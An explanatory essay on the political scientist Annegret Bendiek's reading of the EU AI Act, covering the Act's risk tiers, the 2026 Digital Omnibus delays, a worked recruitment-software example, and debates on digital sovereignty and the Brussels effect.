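# Annegret Bendiek on the EU AI Act and European AI governance

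## Bendiek's work and her reading of the AI Act's risk model

Annegret Bendiek is a German political scientist who has worked since 2005 at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs), a Berlin research institute that advises the German parliament and the federal government. Her SWP profile, *PD Dr. habil. Annegret Bendiek*, lists her fields as EU foreign policy, the Common Foreign and Security Policy, and digital and cyber policy. She was an assistant professor in Bielefeld before joining SWP, spent half of 2014 on the policy planning staff of the German Foreign Office, and was deputy head of SWP's EU/Europe division from 2020 to 2023. She is now a senior fellow in that division and a principal investigator of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database of cyberattacks, according to the author note in SWP's *Cybersecurity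 in the Healthcare Sector* (2026).

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Bendiek, a scholar of foreign policy, sees it as one of several digital laws through which the EU gains influence abroad by setting conditions for access to its market.

### Where AI appears in her work

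Bendiek has published little on AI. Megatrends Afrika's *Publikationen* (2023), a fourteen-page list of her writings up to April 2023, contains no title on the AI Act. Most entries concern EU foreign policy, cybersecurity and data protection. The closest to AI regulation are a 2021 working paper on the EU's two platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and a 2023 article with Isabella Stürzer on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In 2018 and 2019 she worked with the consultancy Deloitte and Viadrina University on a scenario analysis of digital relations between the EU and China that used AI as a tool.

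SWP's profile page lists a selection of her newer work up to August 2026, and it has no title on the Act either. It does include a chapter with Tobias Scholz on how the EU and India pursue digital sovereignty, published in April 2026 in SWP's research paper *The Return of Power Politics to the Market*. One section of that chapter is headed "Artificial intelligence". No commentary or interview of hers devoted to the Act has turned up, though a short press piece could be missing from both lists. Her view therefore has to be drawn from her texts on wider digital policy. The passage on the Act's risk model is a single paragraph she wrote with Stürzer in 2022.

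### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans some uses, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification by the police in public places. Companies may sell systems in the next tier, called high-risk, only if they meet set requirements. This tier includes AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, and stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Lighter transparency rules require chatbots to be recognisable as machines and generated images or text to carry a marking that software can detect. Most other AI systems face no conditions before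 sale.

This design comes from product safety law. Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, a June 2026 policy brief, trace it to the "New Legislative Framework", the scheme the EU uses for goods such as toys and machines. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and the manufacturer declares that the product conforms. They point out that it is new for a law of this type to aim to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

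General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, fit badly into a scheme that sorts systems by use, because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants, so the Act gives them their own chapter. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI Kompakt AI Act* (2024) explains that the duties rise in steps with computing power. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

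### An example: recruitment software from the United States

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. A Texas company that makes software to read CVs and rank applicants would therefore be covered if it sold that software to a German retail chain.

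The company first has to classify its product. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Tools that perform only a narrow procedural task are exempt, but this exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people. The software profiles applicants by ranking them, so it is high-risk.

The company must also run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must check that its training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination, for instance against women returning from parental leave. It needs technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions for the retailer on what the software can and cannot do. A recruiter must be able to understand a ranking and override it. The system must reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company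 needs a quality management system to ensure that all these requirements are met.

The company must then show that it complies. For recruitment software, it carries out this conformity assessment without an outside inspector. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, enters the system in an EU database and appoints a representative in the Union whom authorities can contact. After the sale, it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. The retailer's duties include human oversight and informing its staff and the applicants.

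### What applies in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties binds the Texan company yet. Under the original *Article 113* of the Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws, and the part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

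| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on authorities and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
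| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, lists the new high-risk dates and the new bans in its guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) includes the marking deadline.

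The legislators explain the delay in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were all late, which made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Germany, for example, missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisors, and Monsees and Fuß found its implementing bill still in the legislative process on 27 May 2026.

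The Omnibus also changes some of the Act's substance, though it keeps the risk tiers. It narrows the term "safety component", so that AI which merely adds convenience or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI; originally, they had to ensure a sufficient level. The Omnibus extends concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The Commission may waive individual requirements where sectoral safety law already gives equal protection. More companies may process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

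### Risk classification as a condition of market access

In March 2022, Bendiek and Stürzer, then a student assistant at SWP, wrote about the Act in the SWP Comment *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty*. The eight-page paper argues that the EU should keep using its regulatory power over the digital market as a foreign policy instrument. It covers the AI Act in one paragraph of a survey of EU digital laws, between cybersecurity rules and the platform laws. Bendiek and Stürzer call the Act the first regulatory framework for AI worldwide and describe a risk-assessment scheme "designed to regulate access to the European market". A product's risk category determines the terms on which a company may sell it.

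They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, although they call it an act. That proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators were still settling the point in December 2023. Science Media Center's *Transkript AI Act* (2023) records the law professor Philipp Hacker telling journalists that month that a compromise on "foundation models", the term then in use, seemed to have been found. The paragraph therefore covers how systems are sorted by use and cannot be taken as a judgement on the rules for large language models, which have taken up much of the debate since.

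The description is accurate for the part of the Act it covers. The Texan company may not sell its ranking software until it has met the requirements that follow from the software's risk category. The company certifies itself rather than applying to Brussels or Berlin for a licence, and the authorities step in afterwards if something looks wrong. The strength of this condition on access therefore depends heavily on whether there are authorities able to check. The retailer's duties are hard to read as rules on access, since they concern how an employer uses a product that is already on the market.

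The legislators put more emphasis on the AI Act's purpose than Bendiek and Stürzer do. In the first recital of the 2026 amendment, they restate the Act's aims as a better functioning internal market and the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", together with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. The market comes first in that list, and the legal basis is Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. This gives Bendiek and Stürzer's reading some support. But the purpose of harmonisation is to spare companies 27 sets of national rules, and influence over foreign companies is a side effect that the recital does not mention. Later in the SWP Comment, Bendiek and Stürzer themselves write that the Act is meant to prevent illicit and unethical uses of AI, and they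 call the protection of European citizens' rights the overarching goal.

The difference matters when assessing changes such as the Omnibus. Judged by the law's protective aims, the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk safeguards for another sixteen months. In Bendiek's reading, the problem is instead that foreign suppliers of recruitment software don't have to meet the EU's condition during that time, even though it is written into law.

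### Do unclear rules deter investment?

Bendiek and Stürzer also report that companies in Europe and elsewhere welcomed a framework for a largely unregulated field but feared that it would inhibit innovation. Because nobody knew how strictly the authorities would interpret the criteria for each risk category, a company might lose the incentive to invest in an AI application that it might never be able to sell.

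They reply later in the Comment, in a passage on the Trade and Technology Council, the EU-US forum on trade and technology standards. They argue that a "realistic take" shows such companies can hardly sustain their growth without the European market, so the companies have to cooperate with the EU and comply. Their evidence comes from data protection, and they give no figures on AI companies.

The reply does not fully answer the objection, which was about whether to develop a product at all. The reply deals with a company that already has a product and must choose between complying and staying out of Europe. A software maker that depends on European customers can still decide against developing a hiring tool and sell them a shift planner instead.

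*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), published in November 2025, provides evidence on how companies behave. It draws on 15 semi-structured interviews from September and October of that year and a workshop with 15 participants. The interviewees came from civil society organisations and from large and small companies in fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and legal services. The researchers chose them for variety rather than at random. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave access to its networks. The study is a reasonable basis for learning how companies think about the Act, but it cannot show how many hold these views or how much investment Europe has lost.

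The interviews support the objection that the risk grades lack clarity. Most companies liked the idea of grading rules by risk, and the software group SAP said it preferred one European law to 27 national ones. But several companies could not tell which grade applied to their own products, and an industrial engineering company was still waiting for the official examples meant to distinguish limited from high risk. One interviewee, Carsten Kraus, described clients who wanted a camera to stop a machine when it detected a certain facial expression in the person in front of it, and who did not know whether EU law allowed this.

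In the 2026 amendment, EU legislators conceded part of the point. They acknowledged that the old definition of "safety component" left providers unable to determine whether their systems fell under it and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, which is essentially what the companies had complained about in 2022.

The effects on business are less certain. Hacker and colleagues report that some companies limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business by doing so, that customers hesitate, and that development takes longer. Respondents also described investors as sceptical, particularly towards young companies, but the study includes no investment data. The burden is heaviest for small firms, which have no legal department to handle it. Some companies were delaying full compliance until supervisors were in place.

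Empion, a human resources company whose work is close to the recruitment example, took part. It began its risk analyses and system tests early, and its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible". She said that customers were hesitant, though not enough for deals to fall through, and that full compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies. In her view, those who took the law seriously were at a disadvantage as long as others could ignore it without consequence.

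Civil society representatives disputed that regulation threatens competitiveness at all. Michael Kolain of the digital rights organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie pointed out that nobody yet knew how the provisions would work in practice. The high-risk duties did not apply when the interviews took place, and they still do not. The companies were therefore describing the effect of waiting for rules, and some of that effect may fade once standards and guidance are available.

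The study gives mixed support to Bendiek and Stürzer's reply. Hacker and colleagues' categories of company reactions include avoiding high-risk products, vague compliance, calculated non-compliance and describing a product so that it seems to fall outside the strict rules. Leaving the European market is not one of the categories, which fits the reply's claim that companies cannot do without it. But companies that stay have more choices than Bendiek and Stürzer allow for, and several of these let them keep their European customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The named companies are also largely German or European, so Europe is their home market. The reply mainly concerned companies like the one in Texas, and the study offers little evidence about their choices.

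## Digital sovereignty and what AI rules add to it

Bendiek and Stürzer's claim that foreign companies cannot do without the European market is part of a larger argument about sovereignty. In their 2022 SWP Comment, they describe sovereignty in the digital age as "a process, not a status quo". They judge the EU's sovereignty by what its institutions manage to do, whereas traditionally a state is sovereign if the law recognises it as the highest authority on its territory. In their view, the EU is sovereign to the extent that it can reach a position through open debate at home and then make that position count in international bodies such as the Trade and Technology Council. They call this a "multi-level political practice" because it takes place in the member states, in Brussels and in international forums.

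Technological sovereignty is the capacity to produce key technologies, or at least to secure and control their supply. Bendiek and Stürzer trace both this term and "digital sovereignty" to industry representatives who warned that Europe lacked factories and research spending. They note that some people use the two terms interchangeably, and they don't always distinguish between them either.

Neither term means self-sufficiency. Bendiek and Stürzer consider it unrealistic for the EU or the United States to regain technological sovereignty alone. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) similarly describes AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make independent decisions, "rather than literal autarky".

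The European Council set a wider goal in October 2020. According to ECDPM's *Global approaches to digital sovereignty* (2023), it wanted the EU to complete its digital single market, define its own rules, make autonomous technological choices, and build strategic digital capacities and infrastructure. Bendiek and Stürzer's definition fits the single market and the rules well, but it is less useful for technological choices and infrastructure.

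### The internal and external sides of AI rules

Bendiek and Stürzer distinguish an internal and an external side of digital sovereignty. Internally, the EU deepens integration by adopting common rules on cross-border problems such as liability or data protection. Externally, it sets the standards that companies must meet to enter the internal market.

The AI Act has both an internal and an external role in digital sovereignty. It gives all member states the same ban on social scoring and the same requirements for recruitment software. It also applies these requirements to a Texan company that wants to sell such software in Germany.

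Bendiek and Stürzer argue that the EU needs agreement at home to negotiate abroad with a "credible mandate". Their example is data transfers to the United States, for which the EU had found no new legal framework after its top court struck down the old one in 2020. Germany's delay in naming its AI supervisors is a more recent case, because foreign suppliers have less reason to take the EU's conditions seriously while its largest member state is not ready to check them.

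### From "digital assertiveness" to digital sovereignty

Bendiek connected market rules with influence abroad well before the AI Act. In *The European Union's Digital Assertiveness*, Bendiek, Berlich and Metzger (2015) traced an email through hardware, networks, cloud storage and encryption to the laws that protect it. They found Europe so dependent on US and Chinese components that they called a completely independent European market "inconceivable". As a remedy, they proposed "positive integration", the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's term for common rules that correct market failures, as opposed to negative integration, which removes barriers to trade.

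In that text, Bendiek and colleagues report the European Commission's view that Europe would benefit from big data and cloud computing only if it overcame "attempts at digital sovereignty" and harmonised its national markets. Six years later, Bendiek was using "digital sovereignty" to describe a goal of the EU as a whole.

The 2015 paper also names MP3, SMS and the compact disc as precedents for European standards that outsiders had to adopt. European engineers had helped to develop all three, so the standards came with a product. These precedents are a weak guide to the AI Act's prospects because the Act sets requirements for a technology that Europe largely buys from others.

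SWP's *Europe's Third Way in Cyberspace* (2019), which Bendiek wrote with Martin Schallbruch, combines digital sovereignty with "strategic interdependence". Her 2020 brief for Carleton University in Canada, announced in *New JMCE EU Policy Brief on European Digital Sovereignty*, is subtitled "Combining self-interest with due diligence". The subtitle links sovereignty to obligations towards others, because due diligence in international law is a state's duty to take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to harm other states.

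Bendiek's own fullest account is in *The Impact of the Digital Service Act (DSA) and Digital Markets Act* (2021). She wrote this working paper as a statement for a Franco-German expert discussion in the Bundestag in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In it she counts platform regulation among five large digital projects of the EU. It is unclear which five she means, because she lists five others: data protection, AI governance, cloud development, cybersecurity certification and the screening of foreign investment. She describes AI governance as precautionary and oriented towards the rule of law, and presents the whole list as a response meant to create technological sovereignty.

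Bendiek gives two reasons why AI matters for digital sovereignty. One is surveillance, because facial recognition and social scoring tools that can be used to suppress dissent were already on sale in Europe. The AI Act addresses this directly through its bans and its high-risk tier.

The other reason is that AI could put many people out of work. She cites a McKinsey estimate that companies could fully automate about 30 to 60 per cent of jobs, and fears that people who become economically "superfluous" would strain the cohesion of member states. Since she regards internal unity as a precondition of sovereignty, AI could weaken the EU from within. The AI Act offers little against this danger, because it protects job applicants from biased rankings but does not preserve jobs or compensate people who lose them.

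### The argument from dependence

The 2022 Comment turns these ideas into a case for regulation, which runs as follows:

1. Europe lacks production capacity, large digital companies and, to some extent, digital infrastructure.
2. It has a market that foreign companies need if they want to keep growing.
3. The EU can attach conditions to access, and companies will meet them rather than stay out.
4. Regulation is therefore the "key tool" with which the EU can gain sovereignty.

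For the first step, Bendiek and Stürzer rely mainly on figures about semiconductors, the chips in all digital devices. They write that Europe once produced the most chips in the world, but its share of the global market had fallen to 10 per cent. One Taiwanese company produced 92 per cent of the most advanced type. The EU and the United States together had 21 per cent of manufacturing capacity but accounted for 43 per cent of digital device consumption.

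These figures are for early 2022, and the last pair gives only a rough idea of the gap because it compares chips with finished devices. Bendiek and Stürzer infer a dependence on Chinese manufacturers, although their figure for advanced chips suggests a dependence on Taiwan. The dependence on Taiwan matters more for AI because developers train large models on advanced chips. The AI Act does nothing to reduce it, but the EU Chips Act is meant to do so by supporting research and production in Europe. *EU AI Policies and The Prize of Digital Sovereignty* offers useful terms for this division of labour, calling policies that carry EU standards abroad "centrifugal" and those that bring physical production back "centripetal".

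Bendiek and Stürzer admit that Europe "cannot achieve digital sovereignty alone" and needs to work with the United States. They see the dependence as mutual, since Europe needs American technology and American companies need European customers.

The argument is also most vulnerable here. Market access gives Europe strong leverage only if a foreign supplier would lose more by leaving than its European customers would. The weaker Europe's own industry is, the more those customers would lose. This weakness is a reason for Europe to rely on regulation, but it also makes the threat of exclusion less believable.

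### A hard case: public services on American AI

Suppose a German welfare office used an American language model, running in an American cloud, to assess benefit applications, and the EU fully enforced the AI Act. The Act treats this use as high-risk. The supplier and the office would have much the same duties as the Texan company and the German retailer, and the office would also have to assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights. If the system disadvantaged single mothers, the authorities could demand the records and order the supplier to fix or withdraw the system.

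The EU would be exercising sovereignty by Bendiek and Stürzer's definition, because it would be enforcing its own position against a foreign company. They also write that European public administrations depend on American digital products in their daily operations.

But the Act sets conditions for products on the market and does not require anyone to sell them. If the supplier raised its prices, withdrew the model or offered its best version only to selected customers, the welfare office could not invoke the Act. The authorities would also hesitate to ban a system that benefit payments depended on, and the supplier would know this.

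Control over the data is another problem. Bendiek and colleagues warned in 2015 that US providers had to hand over data stored on European servers when US authorities requested it. They called European legislation "toothless" where data and access requests lie beyond the reach of European law enforcement, and the AI Act has not changed that.

*Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the Network Law Review, proposes a more demanding test. Sovereignty requires a choice between acceptable alternatives, at a switching cost the user can manage. The welfare office would pass if it could move to another model, even a foreign one, in reasonable time. The essay recommends several competing suppliers and realistic contingency plans. A European alternative would only need to be good enough to limit the dominant supplier's power, not to replace it.

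This test is compatible with Bendiek's position. In the 2021 working paper she favours "strategic" interdependence and an international division of labour over cutting dependencies wherever possible. Buying only from European suppliers would also be expensive. ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues that a strict rule on sovereign computing power would mostly burden European users, since large AI companies have already secured much of the available capacity through multi-year contracts. ICLE, a law and economics centre, also helped to prepare the journal issue in which the essay appeared, so its paper and the essay are not fully independent.

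A middle course is to use sovereign AI only where a failure would do the most damage. IAPP's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* gives defence and health care as examples. For the welfare office, the relevant tool would be public procurement, which the AI Act leaves largely to other laws. ECDPM expected the EU's sovereignty package to bring security concerns into purchasing decisions, notably for cloud computing.

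### Regulation without an industry

Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, call digital sovereignty a "false promise". They divide AI into data, algorithms and hardware, and argue that sovereignty over AI requires sovereignty over all three. The EU has done best on data, where its privacy law also binds foreign companies. It has less control over the algorithms of large platforms, and it depends on foreign suppliers for hardware.

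They see little prospect of the EU catching up soon. They cite figures up to 2021 that show private investment in AI companies at 52 billion dollars in the United States, 17 billion in China and 6 billion in the EU. The EU also has no common defence strategy to drive development. Of 60 joint defence projects under the EU's PESCO programme, only one mentioned AI directly. They conclude that regulation lets the EU "influence a field without being able to contribute to shape it". Technology also develops faster than law, so the countries that lead in technology will be better placed to set the standards.

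Bendiek can accept most of these facts. She had already distinguished making rules from creating European competitors in 2021, and the Comment with Stürzer lists the same gaps. Her definition does not require the EU to lead in AI. A job applicant who can challenge a biased ranking benefits from the Act even if the software was made outside the EU.

Her answer to Calderaro and Blumfelde is weaker on defence, the field that concerns them most, because the AI Act does not cover systems used solely for military purposes and so adds nothing to European sovereignty there. Their point about timing is also hard to dismiss. If European officials and companies have little experience of building advanced AI, they may find it harder to write rules that fit the next generation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that Europe can credibly uphold its regulatory model only if it also invests in infrastructure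 and supports its own AI companies.

The EU itself seems to be moving in this direction. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece whose title refers to a model by the US company Anthropic, argues that European leaders confuse the capacity to make rules with the capacity to shape the future. But it also reports that the EU's action plan on cybersecurity and AI calls for a sovereign European general-purpose AI.

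### When strict rules make sense

Papyshev and Chan examine the same dilemma in *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, published in *Electronic Markets* in January 2026. They use a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of actors whose best choice depends on what others do. In the model, EU regulators want to protect local firms' market share but also keep access to leading AI technology, most of which comes from the United States.

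Strict rules turn out to be rational only if they constrain foreign firms disproportionately, because otherwise local firms gain no advantage, and if the foreign firms' technological lead is significant but not overwhelming. Local firms need little protection against a small lead, while a huge one means European users lose too much if the best products arrive late or not at all. Papyshev and Chan apply this to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and find that the provisions' effectiveness also depends on the state of transatlantic cooperation.

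It is uncertain whether the Act meets the first condition. The additional duties for models with systemic risk apply above a computing threshold that few European developers reach, which suggests a heavier burden on foreign firms. But in the interviews by Hacker and colleagues, small European firms struggled most with the high-risk duties.

Bendiek's best reply is that the model's regulators care about market share and access to technology, while she and Stürzer name the protection of citizens' rights as the overarching goal. A rule against discriminatory software can be worth having even if it doesn't help any European company sell more. Bendiek also cautioned in 2021 that European users and companies do not automatically benefit when the EU limits the power of large foreign corporations.

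The condition about the technological lead still matters to her argument, which depends on foreign companies complying. If their lead became overwhelming, European customers would press for exceptions, and the EU would find it harder to insist on its terms. The 2022 Comment does not say how large the lead could grow before the EU lost its bargaining position.

### Infrastructure and resilience in her 2026 work

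Bendiek's recent work focuses more on physical infrastructure. *The EU's New Arctic Strategy* (SWP, 2026), which she wrote with Svenja Holste of Bielefeld University, does not discuss AI but presents submarine cables in the Arctic as a key means of securing Europe's digital sovereignty. About 90 per cent of data traffic between Europe and Asia passes through the Bab al-Mandab strait in the Red Sea, and Arctic routes would be an alternative. Bendiek and Holste put the cost of the Arctic projects at around 4.3 billion euros.

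In 2022, sovereignty depended mainly on setting conditions for other people's products. In the Arctic paper, it depends on having a cable of one's own when another fails, which is closer to what the welfare office would need. But any paper on the Arctic would deal with cables, so this doesn't prove that Bendiek has changed her mind about regulation. She and Holste still see the EU's strength in its rules-based approach and multilateral cooperation.

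In her book *Europas Resilienz* ("Europe's Resilience"), which her SWP profile listed for publication on 31 March 2026, Bendiek explains why resilience is becoming more important and the EU's ambition to shape the world less so. According to the publisher's description, the EU could pursue its ambition to transform others while the United States protected it militarily and its social model had no plausible rival, but neither condition still holds.

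The description is about foreign and security policy in general and does not mention AI or digital regulation. Applying it to the AI Act would shift attention from the external side of sovereignty to the internal side. If no other country copied the Act, it could still protect people in Europe, but the case for it as an instrument of foreign policy would be weaker.

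## The Brussels effect and the AI Act as a global standard

Bendiek's case for regulation as a foreign policy instrument builds on a theory by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Bradford described how the EU exports its standards without relying on international institutions or other governments' cooperation. Companies that want European customers adapt to EU rules, and many then follow the same rules elsewhere.

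### How EU rules spread

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, names five conditions for this:

1. The EU needs a market that exporters cannot easily replace. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Korean and Japanese ones.
2. It needs regulatory capacity, meaning expertise and the power to punish violations, above all by excluding products.
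3. It must want strict rules. A product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold everywhere.
4. The rules must apply to "inelastic" targets, which cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe however strict the rules on toys are, whereas high corporate taxes could drive companies out.
5. Companies must find it impossible or too expensive to keep separate versions for separate markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

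The EU controls only what foreign companies do in Europe unless their conduct or production is non-divisible, meaning that they cannot practically vary it between markets. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives legal, technical and economic reasons for non-divisibility. Companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and leave it undone in another. An online service may be unable to separate European users' data from everyone else's. A single production line is often cheaper than several.

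Bradford speaks of a de facto Brussels effect when companies voluntarily apply an EU rule worldwide. The de jure effect occurs when governments adopt similar laws. Exporters often lobby for such laws because they have already paid to meet the EU standard and want competitors at home to bear the same cost. The best-known digital example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) recounts how Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards globally and how it inspired laws in California and Brazil.

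### What Bendiek and Stürzer add

Bendiek and Stürzer (2023) argue in *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital* (*Digital Society*) that market size explains only part of the EU's influence. They extend Bradford's theory to the EU's internal politics. European policymakers know that their rules can spread, but they can promote a rule abroad only once they have agreed on it at home. The Commission can therefore urge member states to compromise so that it can enter international talks with a mandate. Influence abroad gives governments a reason to agree, and their agreement increases that influence.

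Bendiek and Stürzer say the EU gains "political capital" when its 27 governments agree on a compromise. Negotiating partners know that the agreed text is hard to undo, companies can expect it to last, and other governments can see from it what the EU wants.

They test the idea on four subjects discussed in the Trade and Technology Council:

- **5G networks:** The EU recommended in 2020 that member states exclude high-risk suppliers where necessary, which in practice concerned the Chinese company Huawei. The recommendations were not binding, but Bendiek and Stürzer see in them a unity that impressed investors. They link it to the US chipmaker Intel's plan to invest up to 80 billion euros in the EU over a decade.
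- **Semiconductors:** They concede that the EU lacks the leverage to shape the transatlantic supply chain as it would like. But they argue that work on the planned Chips Act fostered a joint European effort, and that this sign of commitment can help to attract investors from abroad.
- **Platforms:** The Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act allowed the EU to set the agenda, and companies reacted by lobbying. Microsoft signalled that it accepted the rules but asked for more guidance.
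- **Data protection:** This is the negative case, which they carry over from their 2022 Comment: without agreement at home on transatlantic data transfers, the EU negotiated with little credibility.

The cases illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it. Intel had other reasons to build in Europe, including the public investment planned under the Chips Act. In the data protection case, the EU's top court had set requirements that member states could not remove by compromise. Bendiek and Stürzer also do not compare laws that passed easily with laws that needed long negotiation, so they cannot separate the effect of consensus from that of market size.

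Taking all four cases from a negotiating forum is also a problem, because Bradford's mechanism works through companies' own calculations, without negotiations. Political capital may explain why the EU bargains well with other governments, but it is less clear why a software company should care how hard it was to agree on a law.

Bradford had already expressed part of this idea in the 2021 interview, when she said that the Brussels effect had proved useful for furthering European integration. The concept of political capital is Bendiek and Stürzer's own.

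Some evidence on whether policymakers argue this way comes from *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026), a study by the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank that favours a market-based economy. The researchers searched about 200,000 EU documents from 2012 to 2025 for "Brussels Effect" and 24 related expressions and found 71 matches, only two of which used the term itself. The matches were most frequent in 2014–16, during the GDPR negotiations, and in 2021–22, when the Commission was promoting the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

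This timing fits Bendiek and Stürzer's account. However, 44 of the matches are for "extraterritorial application", a phrase that can also refer to other countries' laws, such as US sanctions. Published documents also contain little evidence of what persuades governments in private.

### California, Beijing and the place of AI

Bendiek and Stürzer use consensus to distinguish the Brussels effect from the "California effect" described by the political scientist David Vogel. In the California effect, other US states adopt California's strict environmental standards because companies want to sell in California. Like the EU, California has a large market, but one party has controlled its legislature and governorship since 2011. California does not have to reconcile 27 governments, so in Bendiek and Stürzer's view its laws lack the additional credibility of a European compromise.

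The "Beijing effect", a term from Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, is China's growing influence on data rules abroad. China supplies networks and technical knowledge to developing countries, which then accept Chinese norms along with the equipment. Bendiek and Stürzer argue that this works mainly on dependent states, whereas EU rules also reach the United States, which has the leading technology companies. They add that China can change its laws quickly and with little public debate, which gives its partners less legal certainty.

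The AI Act is not one of the 2023 article's four cases. The article mentions AI only in passing, saying that Chinese companies were not among the top providers, based on United Nations data from 2021. That assessment soon became outdated. Crum describes how the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek increased China's confidence in its own AI.

Bendiek and Stürzer discussed AI more fully in their 2022 SWP Comment, where they write that debate about the Act led to a working group in the Trade and Technology Council and that the EU had successfully set the agenda for transatlantic cooperation on AI. Applying the later idea of political capital to the Act is still an inference from their work. The Act did emerge from long negotiations among the EU institutions, but legislators amended it in 2026, before its main duties for high-risk systems applied. Partners who had expected a durable text may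 now wait for the next change. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) describes a wider shift by the Commission away from the Brussels effect. Bendiek could reply that the amendment was itself a European compromise and kept the risk tiers.

### Cloud providers and Meta

In their 2022 SWP Comment, Bendiek and Stürzer give two examples of companies adapting to European rules. One is the 2021 EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which details how cloud providers should protect personal data under the GDPR. The Commission developed it with private companies, and Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, IBM and Microsoft had adopted its provisions.

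Bendiek and Stürzer call the code "a global first" and say that it ensures compliance without being legally binding. They also write that only companies that comply may offer cloud services in the internal market, which would make the code binding in practice. Under the GDPR, however, following an approved code is one way for a provider to show that it protects data sufficiently. The code is therefore better evidence of cooperation with industry than of exclusion from the market. The AI Act uses a similar instrument in its codes of practice for general-purpose models, which companies help to write.

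Their other example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2020, its executives threatened to withdraw both platforms from Europe after the court ruling on data transfers, then quickly backed down. Bendiek and Stürzer attribute the reversal to the 25 per cent of Meta's revenue that came from Europe. Meta adapted its terms and called for a US privacy law similar to the GDPR.

The head of OpenAI later made a similar threat, saying in May 2023 that the AI Act might lead the company to withdraw ChatGPT from the EU, but dropped it within the week, according to *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024). Neither episode shows what a company would do if compliance cost more than its European business was worth.

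### Bradford's conditions applied to the AI Act

Almada and Radu, legal scholars at the European University Institute in Florence, examined the Act against Bradford's conditions in early 2024. They had little doubt that the European market was large enough, given its wealthy consumers and the demand from businesses and public authorities. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform supports this in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), noting that the EU takes in about 30 per cent of the world's services imports. A digital company that already reaches users worldwide cannot replace lost European users by selling elsewhere.

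Almada and Radu were also confident about the EU's regulatory capacity. The EU had consulted an expert group and hired AI specialists, and it could draw on decades of product safety law. By December 2026 this capacity looks less certain. Bradford's condition includes effective sanctions, and the authorities cannot yet enforce the duties for high-risk AI systems because those duties do not apply until December 2027 or later.

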